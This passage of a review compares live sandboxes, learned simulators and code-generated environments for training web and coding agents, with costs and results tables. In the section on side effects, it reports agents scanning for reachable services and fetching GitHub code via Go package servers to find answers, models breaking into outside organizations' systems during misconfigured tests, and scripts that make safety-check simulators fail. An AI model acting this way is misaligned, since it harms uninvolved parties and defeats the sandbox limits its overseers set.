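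The larger model gained a substantial 9.2 percentage points, but it learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent keeps learning inside the simulator. The experiment also compares the trained models only with their untrained versions, so we can't tell whether training on 8,000 attempts from real sites would have helped more or less.

DynaWeb uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on pages that a transition model predicts. The transition model, a version of GPT-oss-120b trained on recorded visits, first describes how an action changes the page and then rewrites the page to match. This avoids training the model to repeat the parts that stay the same. A model decides whether the agent completed the task.

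As safeguards, Ding and colleagues stopped each imagined attempt after five steps and randomly replaced half of the imagined attempts with recordings of real, successful ones. They started the imagined attempts at random points in the recordings to give the agent practice at every stage of a task.

The step limit makes sense given the simulator's errors. About 36% of actions in Ding and colleagues' data opened a substantially different page, and the simulator got about 12% of these pages completely wrong, which is roughly 4% of all steps. If the errors were independent, 80% of five-step attempts would avoid them, but only 52% of 15-step attempts would. In Ding and colleagues' tests, agents learned best from imagined attempts of four or five steps.

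| | WebArena (replicas) | WebVoyager (live sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Agent trained with WebRL, an earlier method | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| Trained with DynaWeb | 31.0% | 38.7% |
| Same method, but GPT-oss-120b simulates pages without special training | 20.9% | 28.6% |

(A second table in the paper gives DynaWeb's WebVoyager score as 35.4%.) Without special training for the simulator, the agent did no better on live sites than it had at the start.

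In DynaWeb, agents trained only on imagined attempts tended to do worse than the starting agent, while agents trained on a mixture with about 40% real recordings did much better. This is evidence for combining simulation with real data, and some evidence against using simulation alone. Training on the recordings doesn't require new visits to websites, but someone has to collect them first.

### Is DreamGym the only way to train on WebArena?

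Chen and colleagues make a stronger case for simulation alone. They trained DreamGym's simulator for WebArena on 4,800 recorded attempts, mostly by the best agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard. When the agent acts, the simulator looks up similar recorded steps, reasons about what should happen and writes a short description of the next page. It also makes new versions of tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

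They tested three base models with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO (an older method that uses a value function). The table shows the average of the six results for each benchmark:

| | Real environment only, 80,000 steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (imitation shop) | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
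| WebArena (165 tasks) | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Chen and colleagues say that agents trained purely in DreamGym had success rates above 30% on WebArena, but the rates they report range from 9.1 to 14.5%. The 30% figure makes sense only as a relative improvement over the other methods. Agents trained in DreamGym completed about 5 to 13 more of the 165 tasks than agents trained in the real environment.

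Chen and colleagues also call DreamGym "the only viable approach" to reinforcement learning in environments like WebArena, but two earlier methods contradict this. WebRL, by Qi, Liu and colleagues, and WebAgent-R1, by Wei, Yao and colleagues, both trained agents by reinforcement learning on self-hosted websites. Yang and colleagues list both as having public code. Chen and colleagues cite both papers and test on the same tasks.

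The earlier approach also seems to work better. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with WebRL solved 26.7% of the full WebArena benchmark. Chen and colleagues' DreamGym agents, based on the same model, solved 9.1% and 10.9% of a smaller selection of WebArena tasks. The tests differ, but the gap is too large to support a claim that only DreamGym works.

More likely, Chen and colleagues couldn't get training on the real sites to run well. Their four servers allowed only four attempts at a time, and they restarted the sites by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some attempts didn't run properly, and WebArena's grading program gave some wrong verdicts, which they left in the training data. These problems, which they disclose, probably made the real environment look worse than it needed to.

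The same bottleneck affects their claim about speed. They report that DreamGym needed a third to a fifth of the effort of training on the real WebArena, counting GPU hours and the time spent collecting attempts. Yang and colleagues ran 80 to 100 live browsers at once, so a better real system could remove much of the difference.

#### Simulating first and using real sites later

Chen and colleagues claim that training in DreamGym first and then in the real environment improves performance by more than 40% while using less than 10% of the real data. The data figure is correct, since 5,000 steps are about 6% of 80,000. The improvement is again relative, and it exceeds 40% only on WebArena, where training in the real environment had barely worked. On WebShop the change ranged from slightly negative to 15%, and on ALFWorld from slightly negative to 7%.

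The real phase also added only an average of 0.4 percentage points on WebArena after training in simulation. On WebShop, which was easier to run, it added almost 8 points, and the final agent did better than one trained entirely in the real environment. This is good evidence that simulation can reduce the real practice an agent needs when the real environment works well enough to correct the agent's mistakes. But none of these three environments is a live website, so it isn't clear how well 5,000 steps on changing pages would correct those mistakes.

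Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical condition under which improvement in a simulator must carry over to the real environment. The improvement in the simulator has to be larger than a penalty for changing the agent too much in one update, plus a penalty for simulation errors. The second penalty is

2 × [ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in a predicted reward, ε_P is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, and R_max is the largest reward for one step. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the agent effectively looks about ten steps ahead.

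Suppose the rewards are exact and R_max is 1, so the highest possible total is 10. A transition error of 1% then gives a penalty of 3.6, and an error of 3% gives 10.8, which exceeds that total. The guarantee therefore requires a more accurate simulator than DynaWeb's, which got about 4% of steps badly wrong on average and must have done worse on its hardest pages. Agents can still improve without the guarantee, because the formula assumes the worst case at every step. Because of the squared term, errors matter more in longer tasks, which fits Ding and colleagues' decision to stop after five steps.

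### Live and simulated training at equal cost

None of these studies trains the same agent on the same tasks with the same budget both on live sites and in simulation. On WebVoyager, live training after imitation raised the score of Yang and colleagues' agent by 13.9 points, and DynaWeb raised its agent's score by 9.8. These gains can't replace a direct comparison because one agent reads screenshots and the other reads text, the agents started from very different scores, and the two teams tested different sets of tasks.

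Yang and colleagues report about 300 GPU-hours and 54,000 attempts for their main training run, which allows a rough comparison of the costs. The GPU price below is the $3 per hour assumed for software repair, although their newer GPUs may cost more. The browser cost is calculated as if every attempt used its full ten minutes.

| Item | Total | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $900 | 1.7 cents |
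| Judge | $545 | 1.0 cent |
| Browser sandboxes, at 4 cents per core-hour | $360 at most | 0.7 cents at most |

A simulator would replace only the browsers. If an attempt takes ten steps and each predicted page uses 10,000 tokens, the simulator costs 2 cents per attempt at 20 cents per million tokens, which is at least 1.3 cents more than the browser. Getting pages faster would have to cut the GPU cost by almost 80% to make up the difference. That is unlikely because the GPUs also have to run and train the agent.

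On these assumptions, simulating the web doesn't save money, even though live pages are slow. The estimate leaves out the work of keeping live browsers running, any paid service for CAPTCHAs, and the recordings needed to train a simulator. For searching and shopping on sites that tolerate automated visitors, the agent would therefore have to learn more per attempt from a simulator than from the live site for the simulator to be worth using. A simulator has a clearer advantage on sites that block them, provided someone has recordings of those sites.

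A fair test could train three copies of Yang and colleagues' agent, starting after imitation learning, on their 2,200 tasks. One copy would train on the live sites, one in a simulator, and one in the simulator and then briefly on the live sites. All three would have the same judge and the same total budget, which would include collecting the simulator's recordings. Testing on sites missing from those recordings would show whether the agents trained in the simulator had learned general skills or only how to use the recorded sites.

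## Side effects, irreversible actions and slow operations

A snapshot restores only the state it saved, so it cannot undo a change to a shopping basket on a live site or the publication of a package. A sandbox snapshot saves files and, in the larger snapshots described earlier, the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a fast snapshot system, points out that restoring only the files leaves running programs inconsistent with them. Restoring both avoids this problem, but it cannot remove an email from a customer's inbox.

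Restoring a snapshot can make an outside effect worse by leading the agent to repeat it. Suppose an agent pays an invoice at turn 12 and the trainer restores a snapshot from turn 10. The payment still stands, but the agent's transcript no longer mentions it, so the agent may pay again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls this an unrecorded external effect and lists three traditional remedies: idempotent requests, which have the same effect whether they arrive once or twice; transactions, which make several changes take effect together or not at all; and compensating actions, such as refunds, which make up for earlier actions. All three need some cooperation from the outside service, and the paper found no general mechanism that ties arbitrary outside effects to an agent's snapshots.

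Language models also weaken the usual protection against duplicates, in which a service recognizes a repeated request because it matches the first. According to *ACRFence* (2026), restored agents inevitably write their calls differently than before, so the repeats get past such checks. The paper proposes using a second language model to compare calls by meaning and decide whether an irreversible call repeats an earlier one, though that model can also make mistakes.

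### Four kinds of operation

What matters for training is how much of an operation the trainer can take back:

- *Internal and reversible.* The operation changes only the sandbox, as when the agent edits a file or alters a test database. Restoring a snapshot undoes it.
- *External but correctable.* The operation changes an outside system, but a later action can put it right, such as switching a website back to its previous version. The correction takes work, and people may have used the faulty version in the meantime.
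- *External and irreversible.* Examples are a sent message, a payment that the recipient won't return, and a published package that strangers have already installed.
- *Slow.* A model training run or a long build may stay entirely inside the sandbox. The trainer can undo its effects at once but can't recover the hours.

A slow operation can also have side effects or be irreversible. How a command is classified can depend on where the sandbox's boundary lies. For example, sending an email is irreversible if the mail server is on the internet, but reversible if it runs inside the sandbox.

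### One task with all four kinds

Suppose a shop's customer database keeps each full name in one column, and an agent has to split that column into two. The agent migrates a copy of the database, tests it on all of the shop's records, deploys the new version and emails customers about the change. The migration affects only the copy and can be undone. The full test takes four hours. The deployment can be corrected afterwards, but the email can't be unsent.

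The trainer has four ways to let the agent practise actions with side effects safely. The first is to block the sandbox's network. The second is to run a stand-in service, a small executable replica of, say, a mail server. The third is to use a staging account, which is with the real provider but holds only test data. The fourth is to use a learned simulator to predict how the provider would respond.

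| Step | Blocked network | Stand-in service | Staging account | Learned prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate a copy | Enough by itself | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, and harder to reset | Adds errors and saves little time |
| Test all records | Safe, but takes four hours | Doesn't shorten the test | Doesn't shorten the test | Could save most of the four hours |
| Deploy | Every attempt fails | Works for the behaviour that programmers copied | Closest to the real service | Useful if nobody can copy the service |
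| Email customers | Safe, but the agent sees only an error | Accepts messages and delivers none | Safe only if all addresses are fake | Useful mainly for inventing replies |

Deployment is the hardest step to imitate. If the trainer blocks deployment, all eight attempts fail in the same way and GRPO gets no signal from that step. A stand-in could start the new version in a second container and return the hosting company's usual messages. A staging account adds the company's actual permission checks, but the trainer can't restore it from a snapshot, so each of the eight attempts needs its own account or a reliable clean-up. A learned simulator needs no accounts or clean-up, but a deployment changes several pieces of hidden state at once, such as the running version and the database connection, and the models in EnvSimBench usually got such combined changes wrong.

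The email step is easier, even though it is the only irreversible one. A mail server that stores messages without delivering them takes little code, and the trainer can read the stored messages to check the wording and recipients. A learned simulator would help only if the task continued with customers' replies. The case for a learned simulator therefore depends on how hard the service is to program, not on whether its effects can be undone.

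Network blocking also takes more care than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues filter each sandbox's traffic by address, port and protocol. A task can reach the Python package index but not the JavaScript one, and the rules can change between stages. Such a filter can't distinguish a request to read a customer's record from one to email that customer if both go to the same server. DeepSeek's agents also scanned for reachable services and used Go package servers to fetch GitHub code that might contain the answer.

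A mistake in a sandbox's boundary can affect people uninvolved in the training. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, OpenAI concluded in its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" that agents it was testing had probably carried out a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

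Checking each real action against a learned simulator first is not a reliable safeguard, because an attacker can cause wrong predictions too. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) showed this in *False Prophets* with terminal scripts that made simulators fail in up to 95% of cases.

### Resuming without repeating a side effect

Training jobs at DeepSeek regularly lose their GPUs to other jobs, sometimes partway through a long rollout. In earlier versions of the system, the agent loop (the program that passes text between the model and the sandbox) ran on the GPU machines and stopped with the job. The sandbox survived, so its state could differ from what the agent's transcript showed. For example, the training software might restore the transcript to turn 30 when the sandbox had already carried out turns 31 to 34. If one of those commands added a row to a table, running it again would add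 a second row.

The platform therefore kept a log of commands and their results. When a rollout resumed, the platform returned the recorded result of each completed command instead of running it again. This brought the agent up to date with its sandbox without repeating any side effects.

Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the agent loop has run outside the GPU machines, in containers on the sandbox platform. The containers keep the complete state of the rollout, and a restarted training job reconnects to them. Huang and colleagues say this removes the recovery code from the training software and simplifies failure handling. It also avoids repeating actions when a job loses its GPUs, which can happen when recovery relies on replaying a log. If a payment goes through and the machine fails before the log records it, a replay would send the payment again. *Safe to Resume?* describes the same gap between an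 outside service committing a change and the agent's saved state recording it. The problem could still happen if the agent's own container crashed.

Neither method makes it safe to branch from a snapshot. After an interruption, the rollout should continue with the same past. SPROUT restores a snapshot so that the agent can do something different, and the recorded result of the old action doesn't apply to the new one. If the agent in the database example tried eight continuations from just before the email was sent, customers could receive eight emails. With the stand-in mail server, they would receive none, however many times the trainer branched.

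### What a four-hour action costs

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 tasks like the database migration, and each rollout includes one four-hour operation. With groups of eight, a single pass through the tasks takes

1,000 tasks × 8 rollouts × 4 hours = 32,000 machine-hours

One machine would need more than three and a half years. With 256 machines, the pass would take a little over five days. The cost depends on the kind of machine, here at the prices assumed for software repair:

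| Four-hour operation | Cost per rollout | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Database test on four processor cores | $0.64 | $5,120 |
| Model training on one GPU | $12.00 | $96,000 |
| For comparison: the agent's own model in an ordinary bug fix | $0.05 | $400 |

These figures reverse the earlier result for bug fixing, where the agent had to learn 1.4 times as much from a simulated rollout as from a real one for the simulator to break even on cost. If a simulated rollout still costs 8.4 cents, the agent now has to learn only 12% as much in the database case, and less than 1% as much in the GPU case. Even a quite poor simulator could meet these thresholds, but this comparison assumes that many poor rollouts add up to a good one, which isn't true if the simulator keeps making the same mistake.

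### Late scores and outdated policies

Waiting four hours also causes a problem for the training algorithm. Yan and colleagues train asynchronously, updating the model with finished groups while other rollouts are still running. This hides some of the delay, but each waiting rollout still occupies one of a limited number of places. By the time a slow rollout is scored, these updates have also changed the model.

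Yang argues that this makes reinforcement learning unstable when actions are slow. The score belongs to an action that an older policy chose, but the trainer uses it to update the current one. To correct for the difference, the algorithm weights the result by the importance ratio:

importance ratio = π_θ(a | o, g) / π_old(a | o, g)

The numerator is the probability that the current policy would take action *a*, given the observation *o* and the task *g*. The denominator is the same probability under the policy that took the action. If the trainer updates the model every ten minutes and each update makes the action 5% more likely, then after four hours, or 24 updates, the ratio is 1.05^24, or about 3.2.

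GRPO works well only when the ratio stays close to 1, and trainers commonly set limits of 0.8 and 1.2. At a ratio of 3.2, the upper limit removes the action from the update if it scored above the group's average, so the agent learns nothing from four hours of computing. If the action scored below average, the formula applies the full ratio, and a late failure counts more than three times as much as a fresh one. Yang adds that slow actions tend to be rare and can have large effects on the score, so the distortion is greatest for the most important decisions.

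The number of updates during the delay matters more than the delay's length. In the SPROUT training runs, one training step took 2.28 hours, so a four-hour delay would span fewer than two updates and the ratio in this example would stay below 1.2. The trainer can also update less often, but expensive GPUs will then sit idle. Yang's objection is strongest when a few slow tasks are mixed with many fast ones.

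### Predicting experiments instead of running them

Machine-learning engineering is the best-studied case of slow operations, because an agent's solution has to train a model before anyone can score it. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, replaces most of these runs with predictions. The agents practised on competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. A frozen copy of the agent's own starting model read each solution and predicted its score. The team then tested the agents with real runs on competitions they hadn't practised on, and on a second benchmark called DSBench. The scores below are average leaderboard percentiles for the agent with 9 billion parameters:

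| Source of the training scores | GPU-hours | Kaggle test set | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions, with about 10% of groups also run | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Predictions alone produced 56–71% of the improvement from real runs and used 28% of the computing time, so they were more efficient by the test used earlier.

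The mixed method did better still with two corrections. The first adjusts for systematic errors in the predicted scores. If solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 actually score 0.5 on average, the trainer replaces 0.8 with 0.5, and it updates this conversion as new real results arrive. The second gives the groups with real scores more weight when the predictions are less accurate. Without these corrections, the mixed method scored 16.8 and 29.5, below training with real runs.

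These results call for some caution. The conversion can shrink the gap between two predictions but can't reverse their order, so if a trick always makes the simulator rate a worse solution above a better one, the worse solution will never score lower. The theory also guarantees only that the mixed method converges to the same optimum as real training, so the method's lead over real training may be partly luck. And running a tenth of the groups should have added about 84 GPU-hours to the prediction-only run, but it added only 19, perhaps because the agents' solutions differed in length or running time. With the full 84 hours, the method would still have used just over a third of the GPU-hours that real training used.

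Other studies use predictions to choose which experiments to run. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 could pick the better of two solutions 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A run on the benchmark they used can take up to nine hours. Their agent discards the candidates that look weak and runs the rest, and it reached good solutions six times faster than an agent that ran everything. But in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a slightly less accurate selector, right 56% of the time, lowered the final scores of all three agents tested, because a search that treats predictions as measurements may discard its best program without running it.

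Newer language models predict results better. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five of them on 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, the change it ranked highest would achieve roughly 70% of the gain from the best change.

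But its predictions were much better for some tasks than others, with an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted that stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple) would make the result much worse, but the result got much better. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but can't yet replace them. Their experiments also had a 15-minute limit, so they are weak evidence about runs that last hours or days.

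Running time is hard to predict, which weakens Yang's proposal that agents use predicted times to try quick experiments first. *MLE-World* (2026), a simulator trained on the results of such experiments, was weakest at predicting timeouts. Imgrund and colleagues tested two simulators on deliberately difficult scripts they had written. The simulators underestimated the running time in 95% of cases, often predicting less than a second for scripts that took tens of minutes.

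### Smaller trial runs and reused results

A trainer can also shorten the slow operation and still run it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that most of the time in machine-learning tasks goes to processing large datasets. Their 60 original tasks averaged about 4 million examples each. Deleting most of the examples would change the test set and make the old leaderboard scores meaningless, so the team at Meta had language models write 848 new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. Programs generate the data according to a hidden rule, train several baseline models and use the baselines' results to set the score thresholds. The average run fell from 196 seconds to 14, and every score came from real execution.

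The skills carried over at least partly to full-sized problems. After this training, a model with 30 billion parameters won medals in six of 22 real competitions, up from three. The numbers are small, but models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also improved, by two competitions and one respectively. The Illinois and Amazon team trained with real runs, using 1,174 GPU-hours, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they call training on the original tasks infeasible.

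Small runs miss effects that appear only at full size. An agent that always trains on 200 examples never encounters the memory errors that 4 million could cause, and it doesn't learn which methods need more data. Zhou and colleagues excluded rollouts that exceeded a 90-second limit, so their agents received no penalty for writing slow code. A prediction can cover the full-sized problem, but it may be wrong.

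For the database migration, testing a small sample of the records looks like the better choice. If the test time is proportional to the number of records, testing one record in a hundred takes 2.4 minutes, and the 8,000 rollouts need 320 machine-hours instead of 32,000. On four-core machines, that costs about $51. The sample could miss a rare name that the new code splits wrongly, so the trainer should add unusual names to it and run the full test on a few finished migrations.

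Reusing results helps when the slow part comes before the agent's decisions. If all eight rollouts of a task begin with the same four-hour build, the trainer can run it once, save a snapshot and start each rollout from there, which cuts the total from 32,000 hours to 4,000. This gives exact results and needs no simulator. It doesn't help when the slow operation tests something the agent has just written, because each rollout then needs a new result. The case for learned predictions is strongest when the operation is slow, its input is new each time and a smaller version would leave out what the agent needs to learn.

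## Producing enough different environments

A trainer can start ten thousand copies of the container with the date bug, but they all contain the same library and bug. Once the agent fixes it on every attempt, GRPO can learn nothing more from the scores. To keep improving, the agent needs other bugs in other programs, and eventually shops, mailboxes and calendars.

In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how soon practice in a fixed set of environments stops helping elsewhere. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on recorded attempts in twelve sets of replicas. The agent kept improving in the replicas as they raised the number of recordings from 6,400 to about 20,000. But on live websites, its WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and its Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%.

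Cheap sandboxes make an environment cheaper to run, but not to build or check. As in software repair, the trainer can lower the building cost per rollout by running more rollouts in each environment, but the agent then sees fewer different environments for the same total number of rollouts.

Some researchers take an approach between real sandboxes and learned simulators. They have a language model write the environment as a program, and then they run it. The program computes the result of each action, so the model doesn't have to predict it, and the trainer gets a database to reset and inspect.

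### A thousand invented services

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built 1,000 environments this way. Their system is called Agent World Model, but it contains no learned simulator. GPT-5 writes each environment in five stages:

1. *Scenario.* Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model proposes services such as an online shop or a travel planner. Filters keep the services whose users create and change records, and drop near-duplicates.
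2. *Tasks.* The model writes ten things that a user might want to do in each service. The tasks assume that the user has already logged in, and they leave out anything that requires clicking through pages.
3. *Database.* The model designs the tables that the tasks need and fills them with sample records. A task about cancelling an order, for example, needs an order that the shop can still cancel.
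4. *Tools.* The model lists the operations an agent will need, then writes Python code for them. Each call to a tool reads or changes the database. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. *Checking code.* For each task, a program compares the database before and after the attempt. GPT-5 reads that comparison together with the transcript and gives the verdict, which can be that the environment failed and not the agent.

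The pipeline runs components as it generates them. If one crashes, the pipeline returns the error message to the model, which has up to five attempts to fix the component.

Each environment cost 57 cents in model calls. The training runs used 526 environments, which cost about $300 in total, for up to 98,304 rollouts. Construction therefore added about 0.3 cents per rollout, and GPT-5's verdicts added another 0.2 cents per rollout. Under the earlier assumptions, predicting program output for a single bug fix cost about 3 cents.

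Many of these cheap environments have bugs. Two language models reviewed 100 of them and found bugs in 74 and 83, respectively. They judged that the bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible. Many of the other bugs affect only unusual inputs, and the environments' error rate stayed around 4% during training. However, between 24 and 28% of the tasks went unsolved throughout training, depending on the agent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are hard, but if the reviewers were right, as many as half of the unsolved tasks may be impossible because of bugs. The open model Qwen3.5, a weaker generator, produced working code for 77% of the environments, and all of those in the sample had bugs.

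The study also contains a direct comparison with a learned simulator. Wang and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks with the same tools, but had GPT-5 predict what each tool would return. They then tested the agents on BFCLv3 (which tests whether a model calls functions correctly), τ²-bench (customer-service conversations) and MCP-Universe (tasks on real tool servers). These are the results for the agent with 8 billion parameters:

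| | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 26.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 predicts the tools' responses | 52.5% | 31.3% | 6.1% |
| Code runs the tools, judge reads only the transcript | 55.5% | 26.4% | 10.6% |
| Code runs the tools, judge also sees the database changes | 65.9% | 33.5% | 11.2% |

With the full method, running code beat predicting responses on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. But when the judge saw only the transcript, running code won four of the nine comparisons, lost four and tied one. A simulated service has no database to inspect, so the judge presumably graded those attempts from transcripts too. Most of the advantage of real execution therefore seems to have come from more accurate scores rather than more accurate responses to the agent's actions.

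### Copies of existing websites

An agent for ordinary websites also has to handle menus, filters and forms, which tools called by name don't have. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, a system that copies real sites. A coding agent receives screenshots of a site and writes the pages, server code and database for the copy. It then opens the copy in a browser, looks for broken features and repairs them. It also writes Python functions that read the copy's data.

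These functions supply the correct answers. In one task, the agent has to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and price of the first one in the list. A short program does the same search using the Python functions, and its result becomes the answer that the agent must match. If the program fails, the task is invalid.

Copying one site and producing its tasks took an average of 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60. The coding agent failed on 39 of 136 sites, most often because it left out a start-up script or couldn't produce working tasks. Video and document sites were also hard to copy, though a copy can serve dummy files instead of the real ones.

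Four graduate students tested a sample of the finished copies. About 90% of the features they tried worked, although search worked only 81% of the time, and 90% of the tasks were possible. The automatic checks were right on only 76% of tasks, usually because a reset had filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. A deterministic checking program can therefore be wrong about as often as the learned reward model for bug fixes. But unlike the reward model's errors, a trainer can find these by running the checking programs again, which Chae and colleagues recommend.

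They had agents attempt the tasks in 97 copied sites, kept the successful attempts and trained two small models on them. On WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, the success rate of Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 3.0% to 12.7%. Both models also improved on live websites that weren't among the copies. Training on an existing collection of agent recordings helped Llama almost as much on live sites, but it made Qwen slightly worse.

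### Applications behind a login

The strongest reason for building replicas is that an agent can't safely learn to send email or book flights by practising on real accounts. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) divided their training data accordingly, using live websites only for tasks that need no account. On those sites, a filter checked each question the agent asked a simulated user and stopped the attempt if the answer could lead to a purchase, a message or a public post.

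For the rest, the team built replicas of six kinds of application: email, a calendar, media streaming, a tool for managing machine-learning experiments, a marketplace and a scheduling service. People first recorded themselves using an application of each kind. A coding agent turned the recordings into a specification and then into a working program. The first version usually had buttons that did nothing or data that changed inconsistently, and fixing these problems took three to five rounds of human review. The email replica holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with meetings, project threads and regular correspondents that are consistent with one another.

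When a task changes the database, a program lists every row that differs afterwards, and a language model judges whether those are the changes the user asked for. This lets Fara-1.5 practise the last step of a task. It asks the user for permission before an irreversible action such as a payment and then carries it out, whereas its predecessor, Fara-7B, always stopped before such actions.

The 9-billion-parameter version scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. The team also changed the base model, used a better model for the demonstrations and checked them more strictly, so the six replicas may not account for all of the improvement. Online-Mind2Web mostly involves finding information on public sites, so it barely tests the skills the replicas are meant to teach.

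Echoverse, which grew out of the same work, gives clearer evidence about the replicas. It has ten applications, including a bank, a health-records system and a site for booking lodgings, and two collections of small pages that drill a single skill. Pandya and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, all made in replicas. The smaller model's average score on test tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%.

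Reinforcement learning in five of the applications then raised the score on 125 other tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. Of the 353 different tasks used for training, 288 required the agent to change stored data, so each attempt at them would have left a side effect on a live account. The reward included both database checks and a second model's scores for each step, based on screenshots. The reported test scores exclude the second model's scores.

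### Real repositories, including those that won't build

Trainers of coding agents have less need to invent environments, because open-source projects already contain the program and usually its tests. The main work is getting each project to run. DeepSeek's containers used 102,171 repositories in one week, about a hundred times the number of environments in Agent World Model, though several may come from the same project at different dates. Huang and colleagues counted another 53,590 repositories in microVMs.

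Agents can help build environments. DSec had 4,889 microVM snapshots in use that week. An agent that spends an hour installing an old project's dependencies could save its finished session as a snapshot, and later rollouts could start from it. The hour would then be part of building the environment and wouldn't be repeated in each rollout.

Repositories can't supply variety outside software development. A hundred thousand of them contain many date parsers but few working shops with customers and stock. Many projects are also hard to install because a dependency has disappeared or conflicts with another.

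A learned simulator can use some of these projects because nobody has to get them running. *SWE-World* added newly collected GitHub tasks to the public ones for this reason. Writing a replica wouldn't help, since the program already exists and only the environment it needs to run is missing.

The extra tasks still need a known fix and a set of tests. The reward model also receives a list of the tests that should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Trainers normally get this list by running the tests before and after applying the fix. If the project won't build, they have to infer the list from the code, and a wrong entry could go unnoticed. The Qwen team's 4,000 simulated environments start from written descriptions, so they need no installation, but they are similarly hard to check.

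The number of projects that need simulation will probably shrink. The coding agents that build whole websites for a few dollars can also try to repair a broken installation, and a project that they get running can use a real sandbox instead of a simulator.

### Many environments or better ones

The projects that write environments as code have chosen very different balances between number and quality:

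| Project | Environments | Cost or effort for each | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | $0.57 | 12–14% of tasks impossible, according to two model reviewers |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | 500 | 18 minutes of checking and repair | About 5% of tasks impossible |
| VeriEnv | 149 | $3.60 and 83.5 minutes | 10% of tasks impossible, 24% of verdicts wrong |
| Fara-1.5 | 6 | Three to five rounds of human review | Dead buttons and inconsistent data in first versions |

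Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of environments matters. Training an agent in only ten of their environments made its overall score on the benchmarks' tasks much worse, probably because it had adapted to those ten. Training in 100 environments improved the score substantially, and training in 526 improved it further. Chae and colleagues also found that scores generally rose as they added copied websites.

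However, the agents in Agent World Model improved mostly on easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter agent gained 26.7 percentage points on the BFCLv3 tasks that need the fewest tool calls, but only 1.1 points on those that need the most. The thousand services cover many subjects and share almost no code, but they all have the same structure, with a logged-in user, a set of tools and a database. None includes a request that the agent should refuse. After training, the agent's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a reward that always encouraged it to use a tool. Adding another thousand services of the same design would be unlikely to correct that.

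Pandya and colleagues argue that environments should be deep, meaning that an agent can complete every workflow the environment is meant to teach, with effects that the trainer can check in the database. A lodging site with a hundred pages is still shallow if its booking form can't set the number of guests. To ensure depth, they turn the intended workflows into a list of testable claims before writing any code. Agents then check the program against the list, and the environment moves to the next stage only when at least 95% of the claims hold.

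They tested the idea by building a shallow and a deep version of two sites from the WebVoyager benchmark. The shallow versions had short, separate tasks. In the deep versions, early choices affected what the agent could do later. The agents then took their tests on the live sites:

| | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 48% |
| After training in the shallow version | 75% | 48% |
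| After training in the deep version | 85% | 65% |

The Hugging Face test has 37 tasks, so the deep version's lead there is about six tasks. The differences on Allrecipes are probably about two tasks in each direction, too few to show that shallow practice does harm. The training recordings also weren't matched one for one. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The experiment is best read as a sign that longer, connected tasks are worth building.

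There is much firmer evidence about environments that don't work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* examined 500 websites written by a language model, before any repairs. The average site had 12.4 defects, such as a product with one price in the catalogue and another on its own page, or an "add to cart" button that did nothing. More than half of the tasks were impossible. An agent that fails an impossible task gets a low score for actions that may have been correct, so training teaches it to avoid those actions.

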